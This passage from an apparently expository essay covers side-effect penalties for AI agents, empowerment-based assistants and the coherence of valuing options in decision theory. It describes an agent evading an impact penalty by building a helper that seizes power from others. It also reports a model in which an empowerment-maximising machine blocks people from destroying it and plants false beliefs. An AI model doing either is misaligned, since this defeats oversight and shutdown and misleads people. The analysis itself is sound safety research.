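The most surprising result was that five random auxiliary rewards, which had little to do with the task, were enough to discourage side effects on these grids. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, the researchers would have needed an enormous number of random rewards to find one that happened to discourage side effects. With λ above 1, the agent was too cautious and never reached the goal cell. Reaching it ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unachievable, so the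 penalty was λ, which exceeded the reward of 1.

These 2019 tests used grids small enough for a computer to list every state. A crate stuck in a corner rules out a large share of the states on such a grid, so it changes how well the agent can do on almost any random reward. In a real factory, most random rewards would depend on details such as the exact position of specks of dust, which a robot disturbs whatever it does. Turner and colleagues speculate that a small set of auxiliary goals with some relevance to the task would work better there. A robot could first learn to handle vases, to clean and to use the machinery, and then treat each of these as something it should remain able to do. But to choose those goals, the designer must already know something about what matters.

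### An agent that builds another agent

The penalty depends on what the agent itself can achieve, which leaves a loophole. A robot's auxiliary values might add up to 10 if it does nothing and 30 if it builds a helper that obeys its every order. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for building that helper would be 0.67 × 20/10 = 1.34, more than the robot's reward of 1 for reaching its goal. But the robot could instead build a helper that pursues the robot's main goal, ignores its orders and leaves it able to achieve exactly as much as before. The auxiliary values would then stay at 10 and the penalty would be zero, however much power the helper took from everyone else. Relative reachability has the same loophole if it measures only the states that the robot itself can reach.

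Comparing each action with doing nothing makes the problem worse. Once the helper is running, it will carry on whether or not the robot acts, so its later effects are the same in both cases and add nothing to the penalty.

The robot's designer could respond by making it look further ahead when it decides whether to build the helper. That would count against a careless helper, whose work would change what the robot could do, but not against one that takes care to avoid such changes. She could also go back to comparing the world with one in which the robot had never acted, so that the helper's effects would count for as long as they lasted. But a careful helper could also keep the robot's abilities as they would have been in that world, and this comparison gave the agent on the grid a reason to put the vase back.

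Another reply is that such a helper would be very hard to build. It would have to pursue one goal while keeping the robot's ability to achieve dozens of others steady, and the agents in the experiments could only move around a grid. This is reassuring only about weak machines, and very capable ones need a safeguard most.

A more promising answer is to measure what people can do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) points out that both penalties count what an agent's actions rule out from the agent's own point of view. If the measure covers people's abilities instead, a helper that takes power from them makes the result worse no matter who built it. The agent then needs an accurate model of those people and of what the helper will do to them.

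### Assistants that empower people

Several researchers have tried making a machine increase a person's empowerment instead of its own. The machine doesn't need to know what the person wants, because having more control over the future usually helps people get what they want. Du and colleagues built such an assistant in 2020 and estimated the person's empowerment by simulating random actions. In 2024 Myers and colleagues replaced channel capacity with *effective empowerment*, which is easier to calculate because it uses how the person actually acts rather than the best possible way of acting. Both groups worked mostly with simple grids and video games.

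Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help people write code. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but is later based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. A programmer who accepts it then has to spend time repairing it. A better assistant would write the obvious part and stop where there is a real decision to make.

Their method, Empower, finds that point by using a language model to estimate how predictable a piece of code is. It takes code that someone has written, starts at a random place and selects the longest continuation whose probability is above a threshold. For example, suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.3, each given the words before it. The probability is about 0.83 for the first three together and about 0.25 for all four. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest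 the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer. The training requires no ratings from people and no guess about their goals.

The connection with empowerment is an inequality. Effective empowerment here is the mutual information between the programmer's next word and the rest of the program. It can't be greater than the uncertainty, or entropy H, of that next word:

$$I(\text{next};\text{future}) = H(\text{next}) - H(\text{next} \mid \text{future}) \le H(\text{next})$$

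If the next word is easy to predict, writing it gives the programmer little influence over what follows, so the assistant may as well write it for her. The inequality doesn't imply the converse, that a word that is hard to predict gives her much influence over anything that matters. A choice between two variable names may be hard to predict and will affect the text for many lines, so the assistant will stop there too, even though the choice makes no difference to what the program does. As with the blue car and the red one, the measure counts differences that may not matter to anyone.

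Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with a second language model as a simulated programmer, which could accept or reject each suggestion and then add a little code of its own. On 554 problems from a competitive programming benchmark, they compared Empower with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of words. The table shows the share of problems that the simulated programmer solved.

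| Assistant | Simulated programmer | With Empower | With the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every row, though its 2-point lead in the fifth is about the size of the standard error. Some of the alternatives also wrote short suggestions, so brevity alone doesn't explain the gains. The simulated programmers didn't always accept Empower's suggestions more often. When Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer, it accepted 54 per cent of the suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant limited to ten words or word fragments, but only 32 per cent of those from the Empower version. It still solved far more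 problems with Empower.

The researchers then recruited 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was an Empower assistant, and the other was the same model without the training, with suggestions limited to 20 words or word fragments. When asked which they would most enjoy using, 78 per cent chose Empower. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other assistant's. They later deleted 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower and 12.91 with the other. More participants also rated Empower's suggestions as the more relevant, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

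The study with people is weaker evidence for the theory than the simulations. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with about 333 from the other assistant, and Empower's were roughly half as long. People may just have liked being interrupted less, and the study included no assistant that suggested equally little for some other reason. The researchers also used a much looser threshold than in the main simulations, after people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. Every problem was a programming exercise with a clear test for success, so it is unclear how well the method would work on ordinary software.

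The assistant also has only one person to help, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) considers how empowering one person may harm others nearby.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham think that channel capacity is the wrong measure of a person's power because it has no clear connection with getting what one wants. They start with a list of goals that a person might have, where a goal is any set of states she might want the world to be in. For each goal g, they define her capability C(g) as the probability that she would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. The probability comes from a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes and their expectations of one another. Her power in bits is

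$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C(g)^\zeta$$

where ζ is a number greater than 1, and they suggest 2. If she can attain any of four goals for certain, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she has an even chance of attaining any of eight goals, she has only log₂(8 × 0.25) = 1 bit. With ζ at 1 she would have 2 bits in both cases, so the exponent makes reliable options count for more.

Allowing for people's mistakes changes how many options a machine should offer. A diner, for example, may pick the wrong dish more often as the menu gets longer. In Heitzig and Potham's model, if she is about 20 times as likely to pick the dish she wants as any particular other dish, the best menu has about 19 dishes. She then gets the dish she wants about 53 per cent of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 40 dishes, she gets it only 34 per cent of the time and has 2.2 bits. A machine that maximised channel capacity would offer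 her as many dishes as it could.

The same reasoning can lead a machine to check its instructions. Suppose a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and each further step reduces the goal's value to her by 1 per cent. If the machine obeys at once, her capability is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts again if she contradicts herself, her capability rises to 0.96. A second request would lower it slightly, so the machine asks once and then obeys.

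For a group of people, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual figures in a way that strongly protects those with the least power:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here I_h is person h's power, and ξ determines how much inequality matters. With ξ at 1, two people with 1 bit each have a combined score of −log₂(0.5 + 0.5) = 0. If one of them loses her last bit, her term rises to 1. The other person's term can't fall below 0 however powerful he becomes, so the score can't rise above 0, and no gain to him can more than make up for her loss. A machine that maximized the total number of bits would make that trade.

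Heitzig and Potham also predict behaviour that people may not want. In one of their models, the machine usually lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it, because permanently losing its help would leave them with less power. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that would help them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the machine should favour actions with higher scores without always choosing the highest, in case the measure has missed something important. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a 2025 paper with the same approach, describes algorithms for doing this. All the predictions in the 2026 paper come from mathematical models and informal reasoning, without experiments, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

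If a person never makes mistakes, and ζ is 1, the sum inside the logarithm of their measure is Kreps's formula with one taste for each goal on the list. A machine that maximises this sum, and knows which state each of its actions will lead to, acts like an orthodox agent that thinks every goal on the list is equally likely to be the person's own. So the machine is assuming something about what she wants, and the assumption depends on which goals are listed. If a designer splits "have a car" into "have a red car" and "have a blue car", the machine gives cars twice the weight.

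Heitzig and Potham suggest that a machine could instead give each goal a probability and revise it as the machine learns about the person. As its uncertainty shrank, it would become an ordinary assistant that helped her get what it thought she wanted. Potential would matter less, as the argument from ignorance implies it should. They hesitate to abandon potential entirely, because people's goals change and their behaviour doesn't always reveal them.

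A person may also have many goals within reach without acting on her own values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, uses "empowerment" in a sense closer to acting on one's values, in which a good assistant leaves people clearer about what they value and better able to act on it. The study found severe disempowerment in only a small percentage of conversations, but so many people use assistants that thousands of potentially disempowering conversations take place every day. It warns that training assistants to satisfy users in the short term may weaken those users in the long term. This is a reason to be cautious about the preferences of Ellis and colleagues' 18 programmers, who judged each assistant after 15 minutes. A programmer who enjoys having the predictable code written for her may be freer to think about design, or she may be slowly forgetting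 how to write that code herself.

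## Whether a term for potential makes preferences incoherent

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that nobody could formulate a "specific utility of gambling" in their framework without contradiction, but they didn't spell the contradiction out. In *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004) suggested that von Neumann and Morgenstern may have foreseen a conflict with *stochastic dominance*, the principle that replacing an outcome in a lottery with a preferred one makes the lottery better. For example, if the organisers of a raffle replace the bicycle with a car, a ticket becomes more valuable to anyone who prefers the car. An agent who violates the principle can choose a lottery that is worse by her own ranking of its prizes.

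### Separate utilities for certainty and risk

One could model a taste for gambling by adding a bonus to a lottery whenever the agent compares it with a sure outcome. If the bonus may be different for every pair of options, though, it can fit any preferences at all, including cycles. Diecidue and colleagues therefore restrict it. In their model, an agent has two utility functions. She values a sure outcome x at v(x), and a risky lottery at the expectation of u:

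$$V(x) = v(x), \qquad V(p_1,x_1;\dots;p_n,x_n) = p_1u(x_1) + \dots + p_nu(x_n)$$

If u(x) is higher than v(x), she enjoys gambling, and if it is lower, she dislikes it. When she compares two risky lotteries, her preferences satisfy independence and the other axioms. She departs from expected utility only when a sure outcome is involved, so the model is a small change to the orthodox view.

It is also enough to explain Allais's puzzle. Suppose a woman with $10,000 in the bank values money by the logarithm of her total wealth, and reduces the utility of every prize by 5% if there is any risk. She values a 10% chance of $5 million at 0.59 and an 11% chance of $1 million at 0.48, so she chooses the larger prize. But she values $1 million for certain at 4.62, and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing at 4.49, so she takes the sure million,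 as many people do.

However, she also turns down free improvements. Suppose someone offers to replace her sure million with a lottery that pays $5 million with probability p and $1 million otherwise. She can't lose by accepting, but she refuses unless p is at least about 15 per cent, because introducing any risk takes 5 per cent off the value of the million.

### Why stochastic dominance rules out the gap

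The same problem arises for any difference between u and v that affects the agent's choices. Take an outcome x and a better outcome y, and consider a lottery that gives y with probability p and x otherwise. By stochastic dominance, the lottery is better than x for certain, however small p is. So for every p above zero,

$$p\,u(y) + (1-p)\,u(x) > v(x)$$

As p shrinks to zero, the left side approaches u(x), so u(x) can't be lower than v(x). The agent therefore can't dislike gambling at x.

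If we replace y with an outcome z that is worse than x, stochastic dominance makes the lottery worse than getting x for certain, so its value must stay below v(x). As the probability of z shrinks to zero, that value also approaches u(x), so u(x) can't be higher than v(x) either. The two functions must therefore agree, and the agent maximises expected utility.

The best and worst possible outcomes need separate treatment, because nothing is better than the best or worse than the worst. An agent could give the best outcome a bonus for certainty without violating stochastic dominance. But she already prefers getting that outcome for certain to any lottery, so the bonus doesn't change her choices.

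Diecidue and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a way people sometimes bet at roulette. The wheel has the numbers 0 to 36, and zero counts as neither odd nor even. A player bets X dollars on odd and X dollars on even. If zero comes up, she loses both bets. If any other number comes up, she wins one bet and loses the other, so she breaks even. She would do better not to bet if only the money mattered.

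Suppose that she values a sure gain of x dollars at x, and the same gain from a gamble at x + 1, where the 1 is her joy of gambling. Not betting is worth 0, and the pair of bets is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{37}(-2X + 1) + \tfrac{36}{37}(0 + 1) = 1 - \tfrac{2X}{37}$$

She therefore prefers the bets to not betting whenever X is below 18.5. When X is 10, they are worth about 0.46 to her, even though she can't make any money from them and loses 54 cents on average.

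This isn't obviously foolish, since people pay more than 54 cents for other entertainment. Diecidue and colleagues accept that a gap between u and v can have a good practical reason. For example, if every gamble requires someone to sign a contract, the trouble of signing is a real drawback of taking risks. But it is odd that the player feels the full joy of gambling at a one-in-a-billion risk and none at zero. Hardly anything is perfectly certain, so the player would also have to decide which risks are small enough to ignore.

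A bonus that grows gradually with the amount of risk avoids the sudden jump, but it can still violate stochastic dominance. Suppose an agent values a lottery at its expected utility plus its uncertainty in bits. A lottery with a 99% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 1% chance of one worth 9 has an expected utility of 9.99 and about 0.08 bits of uncertainty. Its total is 10.07, so the agent prefers it to getting the outcome worth 10 for certain. This holds however bad the second outcome is, as long as its probability is small enough.

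Other theories adjust the weights of outcomes instead of adding a bonus. In *rank-dependent utility*, an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank among the lottery's possible outcomes. A nearly certain prize can then be worth nearly as much as a certain one. The theory violates independence but satisfies stochastic dominance, so improving a prize always improves the lottery. But if the agent also values sure outcomes by a separate function v, the limit argument applies again.

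### Giving up transitivity instead

Experiments suggest that few people knowingly choose a dominated lottery. Bleichrodt and Schmidt's *A Context-Dependent Model of the Gambling Effect* therefore keeps stochastic dominance and allows cyclic preferences. In the model, an agent evaluates both options with v if either is certain, and with u if both are risky. How she evaluates a lottery thus depends on whether the alternative is certain.

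In their example, u(x) = x and v(x) = √x. Lottery P gives 100 or 0 at even odds, and lottery Q gives 81 or 9 at even odds. The agent can also choose 30 for certain.

| Comparison | Function she uses | Values | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P with Q | u | 50 and 45 | P |
| Q with a sure 30 | v | 6 and 5.48 | Q |
| A sure 30 with P | v | 5.48 and 5 | The sure 30 |

Each choice looks reasonable by itself, but together they form a cycle. Bleichrodt and Schmidt prove that if the two functions rank outcomes in the same order, transitive preferences must follow expected utility.

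A dealer might try to exploit the cycle with a money pump, charging the agent a penny each time to swap the sure 30 for Q, Q for P, and P for the sure 30. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that this works only if she doesn't look ahead. If she knows the dealer's plan, she realises that accepting P would lead her back to the sure 30, so she stops at Q, which she prefers to the sure 30.

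The textbook also describes a sequence of offers that works even if she knows all of them in advance. Suppose she starts with P, and the dealer announces three offers. First, she can pay a penny to keep P and end the offers. If she declines, he will offer to swap P for Q, and if she declines that too, he will offer to swap P for a sure 30.

She works backwards. At the last offer she would take the 30, because she prefers it to P. At the middle offer she would be choosing between Q and the 30, and she would take Q. So at the start she is choosing between P minus a penny and Q, and she pays the penny. She could have kept P without paying by refusing every offer, but she knows she wouldn't refuse them all.

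Commenters on the essay *Expected utility without the independence axiom* disagreed about whether such arguments matter if nobody offers the trades. One objected that a preference expressed in a single experiment isn't a promise to keep trading. Another replied that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had pumped money out of real gamblers in Las Vegas. But even if nobody offers the trades, the agent can't use her preferences to choose when all three options are available, because whichever she picks, she would rather have one of the others.

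### A penalty at every branch

An agent may care about how many steps a risk comes in, as well as how large it is. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, imagine someone who takes 10 per cent off the value of a lottery at every point where the outcome is still uncertain. She assigns a utility of 1 to $100 and 0 to $0.

Option A is a 60% chance of $100. Option B gives $100 with probability 0.5, and otherwise leads to a second lottery with a 20% chance of $100. The total chance of winning in option B is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as in option A. But she values them differently:

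$$A:\; 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$$

$$B:\; 0.9\,\big(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.2\big) = 0.531$$

Option B is worth less because she subtracts the penalty twice if she reaches the second draw. She would pay a little to have one draw instead of two, even though the number of draws doesn't affect her chance of winning. This conflicts with the assumption that lotteries are equally good if they give the same outcomes the same probabilities. The penalty also violates stochastic dominance. She values a certain $100 at 1, but she values a lottery that pays $101 with a tiny probability and $100 otherwise at only about 0.9. Gelman and Mikhaeil don't call her preferences wrong, since she may dislike suspense and two draws may mean more of it.

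A 10% *bonus* at each branch can make a chance of a prize worth more than the prize itself. Suppose a woman who enjoys suspense has a 60% chance of $100. Five preliminary draws come before the final one, and each raises or lowers her chance by one percentage point, at even odds. Her average chance of winning is still 60%, but she applies the bonus six times. If $100 for certain is worth 1 to her, the lottery is worth 1.1⁶ × 0.6 ≈ 1.06, so she prefers the lottery. By adding more preliminary draws, an organiser could make her prefer even a tiny chance of the money to having it. A designer who gave a machine such a bonus would have to decide what counts as a branch, and the machine could gain by dividing one event into many.

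### Weighing harms above benefits

Some statisticians have proposed utility functions that depend on what would have happened under another treatment. A doctor who wants to "first do no harm" might consider it worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died. Gelman and Mikhaeil test a simple version of this rule, in which a new treatment scores +0.5 if it saves a patient, −1 if it kills one and 0 if it makes no difference.

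They apply it to two games of Russian roulette. The old gun kills the player with probability 1/6 and the new one with probability 1/7. Anyone who has to play should switch to the new gun. If the results of the two guns are independent, the possibilities are as follows.

| | Would survive the new gun | Would die from the new gun |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive the old gun | Probability 30/42, score 0 | Probability 5/42, score −1 |
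| Would die from the old gun | Probability 6/42, score +0.5 | Probability 1/42, score 0 |

The expected score of switching is

$$0.5 \times \tfrac{6}{42} - \tfrac{5}{42} = -\tfrac{1}{21}$$

The rule therefore rejects the safer gun. It also rejects the opposite switch, which has an expected score of −1/12, so a player who follows it should keep whichever gun she has. The safer gun differs only in giving a higher chance of survival, so the rule violates stochastic dominance.

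The trouble comes from treating the result of each gun as a fixed fact about the player, as if she were already the sort of person whom the new gun would kill. Gelman and Mikhaeil propose *stochastic potential outcomes* instead. On this approach, each player has a probability of surviving each gun, not a settled result. One first works out the utility of each gun for her, which is 5/6 for the old one and 6/7 for the new one, and only then applies the rule about harms and benefits. The new gun is better for everyone, so switching counts as a benefit and harms no one:

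$$0.5 \times \left(\tfrac{6}{7} - \tfrac{5}{6}\right) = \tfrac{1}{84}$$

The repair depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose an antidote for a deadly snakebite fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote fails in the one-seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as before. But now there are patients who would survive with the old antidote but die with the new one, so Gelman and Mikhaeil keep each patient's results fixed. The expected score is −1/21 again, and the rule favours the old antidote.

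They regard this difference as an advantage, because what counts as harm depends on which features of a case someone can control. A doctor may have a reason not to cause the death of a patient who would otherwise have been safe. But if nobody can test for the conditions, a snakebite patient faces the same two risks as the player, and she should ask for the new antidote if she cares only about surviving. The doctor's rule would deny her the antidote because her danger comes from her genes instead of a spinning cylinder.

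### Writing the chance into the outcome

A defender of the roulette player can say that her outcomes were described incompletely, because breaking even after an exciting spin is not the same as breaking even at home. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss this strategy and quote a principle for it from the philosopher John Broome, that two outcomes are different exactly when they differ in some way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

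If it is rational to enjoy a spin, the player's v and u become parts of a single utility function. Breaking even has a utility of 0 at home and 1 after a spin. She maximises expected utility and no longer violates stochastic dominance, because she prefers most of the results of betting to the result of staying at home. The same approach works for fairness, a choice between dishes and the lack of suspense in a single draw.

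It also blocks the limit argument at its first step. The proof requires a lottery that gives outcome x with probability near 1, where x is an outcome the agent could also have had for certain. If x is "$10 without gambling", no such lottery exists, because anyone who gets $10 from a lottery has gambled.

This creates a problem, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to such lotteries too. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the mother's treat as an example. Take the outcomes "Abbie gets it, but not by chance" and "Ben gets it, but not by chance". A lottery between them is impossible, because whoever won would get the treat by chance. Completeness still requires the mother to rank this lottery against everything else. If she declines, the theorem no longer applies to her, and nobody can use her attitudes to lotteries to measure her utilities. Savage's theory has the same difficulty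 with impossible acts.

Jeffrey's theory avoids this, because the mother would only have to rank the proposition "Abbie or Ben gets the treat, but not by chance", which could be true. But such rankings are far removed from any choice she could make, so they are harder to check.

Baccelli and Mongin also object that people who rewrite outcomes often stop too soon. In Allais's puzzle, they add regret to the outcome in which someone gambles and gets nothing when she could have had a sure prize. But someone who takes the sure prize may also regret it, if she learns that the gamble would have paid more. Once they add regret to every outcome where it belongs, the new description might not fit the preferences it was meant to explain.

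Baccelli and Mongin also complain that rewriting saves an axiom only by making it irrelevant. Independence required the two choices in Allais's puzzle to go together because they differed only in a common part. After the rewriting they also differ in whether getting nothing brings regret, so the axiom no longer applies to them and neither forbids nor supports the usual answers. Baccelli and Mongin would like it to imply one answer given the other. They tried using economists' existing theories of regret and disappointment, but found that these could either preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's preferences, not both.

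### When any choice is coherent

If an agent may add anything she likes to the description of an outcome, she can make any behaviour coherent. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that after such rewriting "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without limits on rewriting, the theory becomes empty, both as a description of people and as advice to them. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* reports that Broome also warned that rewriting can make the requirements of rationality, including transitivity, vacuous.

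An online essay, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, shows how behaviour can constrain a utility function that depends only on the final outcome. Suppose a robot can move from any room in a house to any other at each step but always stays where it is, and its utility depends only on which room it is in at the end. If its behaviour is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall, because the robot stays in the kitchen when it could go to the hall. The hall must also be at least as good as the kitchen, because the robot stays in the hall when it starts there. The same holds for every pair of rooms, so we can conclude, without offering the robot any trades, that its behaviour is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good.

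If the robot also receives rewards along the way, a reward for standing still makes that behaviour optimal, and a suitable choice of rewards can do the same for any other behaviour. The essay concludes that coherence is a constraint only once someone has specified what the utility is about, such as the state of the world at a distant time. A potential term with no fixed definition therefore removes that constraint.

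Broome allows two outcomes to be treated as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This excludes some silly descriptions, but it requires a separate account of which preferences are rational, and the axioms don't supply one. The philosopher James Dreier also objected that there might be a good reason for an odd choice that wasn't the chooser's own reason. If someone takes the smaller piece of cake because she has muddled her preferences, she isn't consistent just because a politer person would have taken it too. Baccelli and Mongin think the chooser's actual preferences are the better test, though it can be hard to find out whether she sees the outcomes as the theorist does.

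*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) takes the calmer view that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already contains everything relevant to the agent, and so does not address whether the description is legitimate. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that many respectable scientific theories make predictions only together with other assumptions. For example, we can safely assume that players in a world chess championship want to win, and we can then easily find moves that don't maximise their expected utility. Schwarz would therefore keep the rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utility function.

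For potential, this means deciding what the term depends on before looking at the agent's choices. If Beth says that having a second dish on the menu is worth 2 to her, she should accept a menu whose best dish is 1 worse to get it. If she refuses, and hasn't changed her mind, she is incoherent even though the menu is part of the outcome. But if we let her bonus vary from one menu to the next in whatever way fits her orders, it doesn't explain them.

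### Risks already run

Another defence is to keep the outcomes as sums of money and question whether an agent who violates independence does badly. The usual argument that she does depends on a sequence of choices. In one example, an urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. Ticket A pays £1,000 if the ball drawn is green or blue, and ticket B pays £1,200 if it is green. Like many people faced with Allais's puzzle, the agent prefers B, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize is larger. She also likes certainty, so she would take a sure £1,000 over a 95% chance of £1,200.

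Suppose she owns A and pays £1 to exchange it for B. Someone then draws a ball and tells her only whether it is red. If it isn't, A has become a sure £1,000 and B a 95% chance of £1,200, so she pays another £1 to change back. She finishes with £998, but would have had £1,000 if she had kept A. If the ball is red, she is £1 worse off than if she had kept A.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, identify two assumptions behind this argument. *Consequentialism* requires that a choice depend only on what can still happen. *Reduction* requires an agent to rank plans as she would rank the lotteries they amount to. If she accepts both assumptions but her preferences between lotteries violate independence, there will be plans she prefers at the start and abandons later.

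Looking ahead protects her from paying twice, but not from every loss. If she knows that she will want to change back, she won't pay for B in the first place. She then ends up with A, although she would rather commit to B and might pay someone to hold her to it. She could avoid this by planning to keep B and sticking to the plan even once she prefers A. But most decision theorists think that a rational agent predicts her later choices and decides what to do now on that basis.

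Machina denies that she would want to change back. In his view, the agent has borne the risk of a red ball, and that risk still counts after it has passed, just as having eaten dinner affects what a person orders next. So when the woman learns that the ball isn't red, he thinks she should go on judging the tickets as parts of the whole lottery. She still prefers her ticket's 19% chance of £1,200 to the other's 20% chance of £1,000, so she keeps B and the money pump stops.

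This is most convincing when the past risk gave someone what he was owed. If the mother's coin comes up for Abbie, Ben may ask for another toss. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would agree, since she would again prefer a toss to handing over the treat, and she would never stop tossing. But if she takes the first toss into account, she can tell Ben that he has had his chance. The case is weaker for the woman with the ticket, because nobody had a claim on the red balls, and it is harder to see why having escaped them should make her less keen on a sure £1,000.

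Bradley and Stefánsson give a reason that could cover more cases. They suggest that chances can have diminishing marginal value, so that a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. An agent who values chances like this has a reason to spread them evenly, and what she should do next can depend on which chances people have already had. They argue that she may then reject both Consequentialism and Reduction in the right circumstances. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes the related point that if an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects are among her ultimate aims, a sequence of choices that costs her money doesn't show that she has failed by her own standards.

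Machina's reply and Broome's are more similar than they seem, because "£1,000 after escaping an 80% risk" can itself be written as an outcome. The woman's later choices then depend on the past only because her outcomes do. Both replies also share a weakness, since someone who has changed her mind for no reason could always say that a past risk had made the difference. A defender of Machina must therefore say in advance which past risks matter and how much.

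Even if rationality doesn't require independence, an agent who gives it up may come close to maximising expected utility when she makes many choices. *Expected utility without the independence axiom* considers a long series of independent lotteries, each with an average gain of at least some fixed amount and a limited spread. If a single lottery has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, a hundred have a total mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, so the spread falls from twice the mean to a fifth of it. An agent who judges the series as a whole therefore faces little risk relative to her expected gain, and should accept nearly all of the lotteries. The proof assumes that a lottery with hardly any spread is worth almost as much as its average, which excludes a fixed penalty for any risk. It also assumes that she doesn't love risk, so it gives no reason to expect a bonus for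 gambling to fade.

### Which terms fail

Whether a term for potential makes an agent's preferences incoherent depends mainly on where the agent puts the term. In the table, outcomes are ordinary results such as money or survival, except in the last row.

| Potential term | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|
| A fixed bonus or penalty for any risky lottery | Stochastic dominance |
| A different utility function whenever one option is certain | Transitivity |
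| A percentage penalty at every branch | Stochastic dominance, and equal value for lotteries with the same probabilities |
| A percentage bonus at every branch | Stochastic dominance, and equal value for lotteries with the same probabilities |
| A bonus for bits of uncertainty | Independence and stochastic dominance |
| Counting harms above benefits when each person's result is fixed | Stochastic dominance |
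| Weights that depend on an outcome's rank | Independence |
| Choice, fairness or excitement as part of the outcome | None of these, if the definition is fixed in advance |

Conflicts with stochastic dominance and transitivity are the most serious, because the agent can end up with something she ranks below what she could have had. A conflict with independence alone is less damaging, since Machina's agent can avoid the pump by taking past risks into account. The assumption about equal probabilities is even less compelling as a requirement of rationality, and someone who dislikes waiting through several draws has an ordinary reason to violate it.

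If outcomes include potential, an agent can value options and chances coherently, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's method can no longer be used to measure its utility. It also means that machines that value potential can't be called incoherent just for doing so. A machine that gets a fixed reward at every step for the options it still has is maximising a coherent utility function over histories, even if it never uses any of them.

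## Whether an agent that values its options will use them

The voucher holder redeems it as soon as she learns what good B is worth, because after that she gains nothing by waiting. If her utility function also assigns value to keeping the voucher, she may never redeem it, even though her preferences are coherent.

### A daily bonus for the voucher

Suppose the news has arrived and the better good is worth v. The holder now gets a bonus b for each day she leaves the voucher unspent, and she still discounts by a factor of 0.9 a day. If she never redeems it, the bonuses are worth

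$$b + 0.9b + 0.9^2b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-0.9} = 10b$$

If she waits n days and then redeems it, she gets n bonuses and a discounted prize, which together are worth

$$10b + 0.9^n(v - 10b)$$

When v is greater than 10b, this total is highest at n = 0, so she redeems the voucher at once. When v is less than 10b, the total rises with every day she waits but never reaches 10b, so her best plan is to keep the voucher forever.

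| Daily bonus | Worth of keeping it forever | If the better good is worth 6 | If the better good is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | Redeems | Redeems |
| 0.8 | 8 | Keeps | Redeems |
| 1.1 | 11 | Keeps | Keeps |

She won't change her mind later, because she faces the same choice with the same numbers every day. Nobody can run a money pump on her, and she has nothing to regret. Someone who values having a voucher for its own sake at 1.1 a day, as a collector might value an unopened bottle, is right to keep it. But if a designer added the bonus only because vouchers tend to lead to good things, then the designer has given the holder the wrong utility function, even though she reasons soundly from it.

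A small bonus is enough to make a patient agent keep the voucher forever. With a daily bonus of b and a discount factor of γ, doing so is worth b/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, any bonus above 0.1 a day outweighs a prize of 10, and at γ = 0.999, any bonus above 0.01 does. A robot rewarded at every step for its empowerment has the same reason to avoid anything that would use up its options.

A smaller bonus can still make an agent wait too long. Before the news, a holder with a discount factor of 0.7 should take good A at once, since A is worth 6 and waiting is worth 5.6. A bonus of 0.5 a day raises the value of waiting to 6.1, so she waits and loses 0.4, measured by her original utilities.

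### The bicycle that rode in circles

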